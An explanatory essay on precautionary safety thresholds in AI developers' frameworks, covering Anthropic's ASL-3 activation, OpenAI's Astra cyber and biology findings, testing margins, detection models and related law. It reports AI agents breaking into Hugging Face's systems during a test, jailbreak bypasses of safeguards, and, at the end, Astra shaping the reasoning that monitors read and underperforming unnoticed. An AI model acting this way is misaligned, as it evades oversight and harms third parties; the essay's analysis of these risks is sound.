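In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of protections against theft of the model's weights and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model to receive these protections, although the company had not established that the model needed them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Anthropic as calling the step a "precautionary and provisional action", which the company took because it could not clearly rule out the risk.

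Anthropic could apply the rule without a long delay because it had prepared. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began building the safeguards when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them. A developer with no safeguards ready would have to hold the model back, so it would have a strong incentive to conclude that the risk can be ruled out.

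The decision was also reversible. Anthropic wrote that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard "than we are sure is needed", and that it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests put Opus 4 below the threshold. Under this rule, Anthropic accepts more false alarms to avoid misses. A false alarm burdens Anthropic, as well as legitimate researchers when the safeguards block their questions. Anthropic limited that burden by aiming the new deployment measures narrowly at weapons work, especially long workflows that cover the whole process.

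Anthropic also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next standard, ASL-4. Obsolete objected that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4, including its warning tests, before reaching ASL-3. Anthropic replied that it had changed how the levels work in October 2024, and that its current policy did state the capability thresholds for ASL-4. The policy did not include the detailed warning tests, so outsiders could not learn from it which results would have stopped Anthropic from ruling out ASL-4.

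### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments, but published no scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI gave Astra that classification on 1 September.

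By then Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This was weak evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and the model might have seen the known ones in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra took control of the program much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

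OpenAI's experts then directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control.

The expert-led tests were the most important new evidence because they produced successes and most closely matched the threshold's wording. Deciding whether the threshold had been crossed still required some judgement, because it refers to "many" hardened critical systems and the announcement describes only a few targets.

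OpenAI acted on the August finding before the September one confirmed it. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The effects of the precautionary finding are therefore hard to separate from those of the incident.

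OpenAI applies the same burden of proof to individual alerts. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

After release, many of the false alarms affect users. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but the task stops if software is calling the model directly. A miss would harm the owners and users of whatever systems an attacker breaks into, most of whom are not OpenAI's customers.

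Developers can still release a model designated Critical. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 27 October 2026) reported that OpenAI had released a second model at this level to paying ChatGPT users and developers, at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra. Once a developer has such protections, a Critical designation for its next model is much less of a burden, so it has less reason to resist the finding.

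The decision then depends on whether the safeguards work, which is also uncertain. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get past the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. Other protections, such as classifiers and account bans, have to stop many of the attempts that get past the refusals.

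### Margins and alert levels

The "cannot rule out" standard specifies what a developer should do after a worrying result. With a safety margin, that result comes earlier because the developer acts at a capability level below the dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

The margin between the alert level and the capability threshold has to cover both measurement error and growth before the next test. Suppose a capability index rises by 15 points a year and each estimate has a standard deviation of 3 points. With tests six months apart, a model could be 7.5 points below the threshold at one test and reach it just before the next. To have a 95% chance of flagging that model at the earlier test, the developer needs to allow another 1.64 × 3 = 4.9 points for error, which puts the alert level 12.4 points below the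 threshold.

| Time between tests | Alert level, in points below the line | The same distance in months of progress | Chance that a model 10 points below the line sets off the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.2 | 5 | 10% |
| 2 months | 7.4 | 6 | 20% |
| 6 months | 12.4 | 10 | 79% |
| 12 months | 19.9 | 16 | Over 99% |

More frequent testing allows a smaller margin and so causes fewer false alarms per test. The overall gain is smaller than the per-test rates in the last column, because a model tested three times has three chances to set off the alert. If the errors are independent, a model that stays 10 points below the line has a 48% chance of setting off the alert at least once in three tests two months apart.

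These figures assume that the developer knows where the threshold is. If its position is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the margin for six-monthly tests grows from 12.4 points to 18.5, or about 15 months of progress.

The sixfold scaling buffer in Anthropic's first policy was a margin of this kind, based on training instead of test scores. A sixfold margin lasts about ten months at the ninefold yearly gain in the company's later example, and about five months at twice that pace. Such a margin is also useful only if the developer can predict how much capability a sixfold increase will bring, and Anthropic could not predict this with confidence.

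Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are meant to show that a model may reach a dangerous capability threshold before the next round of tests. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. It responded by speeding up its work on safeguards.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. If the response is only more testing and preparation, the developer does some work that it may not need. Full safeguards could restrict users for months before any model is dangerous, or indefinitely if capability levels off below the threshold.

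### How a crossing can go unnoticed

A developer can follow any of these rules only if its tests detect the capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* models how often tests do this. It places all dangers on one scale of severity and assumes that tests can be ordered along it. It also assumes no false positives, so the evaluator's estimate, which is the most severe danger detected, can be too low but not too high.

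If the tests have the same sensitivity k at every level of danger, the chance that they have missed a crossing is:

probability of a miss = e^(−k × (capability − threshold))

The chance of missing the crossing falls as the model moves further past the threshold. The model's capability must exceed the threshold by about 3/k before there is a 95% chance of detecting the crossing. The estimate is also biased low, falling short of the true danger by about 1/k on average once the model is well above the bottom of the scale.

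In the paper's illustrations the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and capability rises by 1 in each period. The published results correspond to these sensitivities:

| Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Below 0.01% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
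| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 |

The bottom two rows describe evaluators who have hardly any tests for dangers much beyond the threshold. The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second row, but only because it leaves out the 41% of crossings that go undetected. A developer that reports how quickly it noticed past crossings could therefore look better as its tests get worse.

If almost all the tests are instead for dangers above level 6, the evaluator may eventually detect the crossing, but the delay is on average about one period longer than with consistent testing, and there is little sign beforehand that the danger is growing. The paper therefore recommends dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. With only the nearer tests, the bias keeps growing, because each estimate that is too low leads the evaluator to aim the next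 tests too low.

In one simulation of competition, developers pay for good tests at first but spend less on new ones as the commercial rewards of AI increase. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, and the bias shrinks. Then capability exceeds what the tests can measure, and a large bias appears just past the threshold. The earlier accuracy could mislead people into thinking they understood the danger well. Competition can also make people more willing to dismiss a warning as a false positive when a release deadline is close, in which case early detection doesn't help.

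The paper's numbers are illustrative. It says that the sensitivity of real evaluations is difficult to work out and that its assumptions probably don't hold in practice. The model also assumes there are no false positives, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a larger set of tests would cause.

The time between tests causes a further delay, even if every test is perfect. When a capability doubles at a constant rate:

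growth between tests = 2^(months between tests / doubling time in months)

If a capability doubles every four months and is tested every six months, it can grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, between tests. If the danger threshold were a time horizon of 10 hours, for example, a model could score just below it on one test and its successor could score about 28 hours on the next.

| Time between tests | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
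|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |

If a test also has a 30% chance of missing the capability, then three times out of ten a developer that tests every six months will not find out until a year after the last clear result. By then the capability may have grown eightfold, and any time spent building safeguards after the discovery adds to the delay.

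A developer can also calculate how often to test from the growth it is willing to accept between tests. To keep growth below a factor of 1.5 with a four-month doubling time, it has to test every 2.3 months. If the doubling time falls to three months, it has to test every 1.8 months, so a fixed schedule becomes less safe when progress speeds up. Infrequent testing saves the developer money and staff time, but the people exposed to the model bear the risk of a missed threshold crossing.

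### Judgement when the tests are saturated

Astra's biology results show how much judgement a precautionary rule can require. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High threshold, which concerns helping novices with known biological threats. For three of them, OpenAI compares the model with roughly the 80th percentile of human experts. For the fourth, which tests tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down), it uses the score experts would get if the most common expert answer to each question counted as correct.

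| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Counting refusals as correct changes the result only on the tacit knowledge test. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or evasive answers and 6 wrong ones. It would have exceeded 80% if it knew the answers to at least 11 of the 16. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, though the questions it refused may have been harder.

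Three of the four results were above their thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. But it thinks two of those three tests may have become saturated, and says laboratory studies might eventually change the conclusion. The thresholds are also imprecise. OpenAI set the one for unpublished protocols at the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, so it depends on the two or three best.

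For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, three of them new. Astra didn't reach the indicative threshold on any of them, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. OpenAI acknowledges that thresholds for the new tests were difficult to set. It based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for one test, and expects to revise them. If they are too high, OpenAI could fail to recognize a model with Critical capability, and the public could be harmed.

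Judgement plays an even larger part in assessing automated research. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for this capability. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing their own goals and explain how it had dealt with them. In a risk report the same month, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model.

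METR reviewed this argument and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that in earlier research it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More broadly, METR objected that the report left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, which could also contribute to the risk.

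A single missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose 15 of 16 respondents say a model could not replace a junior researcher, and the last has not answered. The 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say it could is 17% if the last person says no and 26% if that person says yes. Both figures describe staff opinion, not the probability that the model can do the job, because all the respondents could be wrong in the same way.

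METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in a key field. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, because many people had used it by then and somebody would probably have noticed. But a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have this kind of evidence.

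METR recommended a larger survey with better questions, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Expert judgement isn't inherently biased towards false alarms or misses, but the developer usually chooses the experts, writes the questions and summarises the answers, and it has a commercial interest in a reassuring conclusion. Outside review reduces this problem, but METR's review came about three months after the report, when the model was already in use.

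### What the law requires

Stelling and colleagues describe two laws that give developers' safety frameworks a legal role. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, which must also cover models used only inside the company.

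The Code is more specific about uncertain evidence. Signatories to its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, commit to defining measurable risk tiers based on what models can do and to including a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also estimate when they expect a model to pass the highest tier reached so far. They must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. The margin makes false alarms more likely and missed crossings less likely, but each company still proposes its own tiers and sets the size of its margin.

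SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A developer must describe how it sets and assesses its thresholds and how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't specify a margin or require an outside audit. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

A fine of this kind puts the most pressure on companies that have made precise promises. A developer that commits to testing every two months breaks its framework if it waits three, while one that says it "may consider" a pause can hardly break that commitment. Stelling and colleagues found such wording in most of the 12 frameworks they examined, and it was often unclear who made the final decision. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could allow standards to fall across the industry.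 Where a framework leaves the response to an uncertain result open, it is easiest for the developer to carry on, which makes misses more likely. People outside the company bear most of the harm from those misses.

Even when outsiders test a model, its developer may still decide whether to release it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a general method for bypassing the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not properly check the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only the company's word that the model was safe to release, and argued that developers should not make that decision.

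A developer that adopts a stricter default on its own also risks falling behind its rivals. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. It proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold. This would extend the burden of proof behind "cannot rule out" to the whole industry, though OpenAI concedes that applying such standards will always require some judgement.

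For the first of these thresholds, OpenAI suggests focusing on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which may be hard to show. According to Astra's system card, the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra was also able to underperform without being noticed when testers instructed it to.
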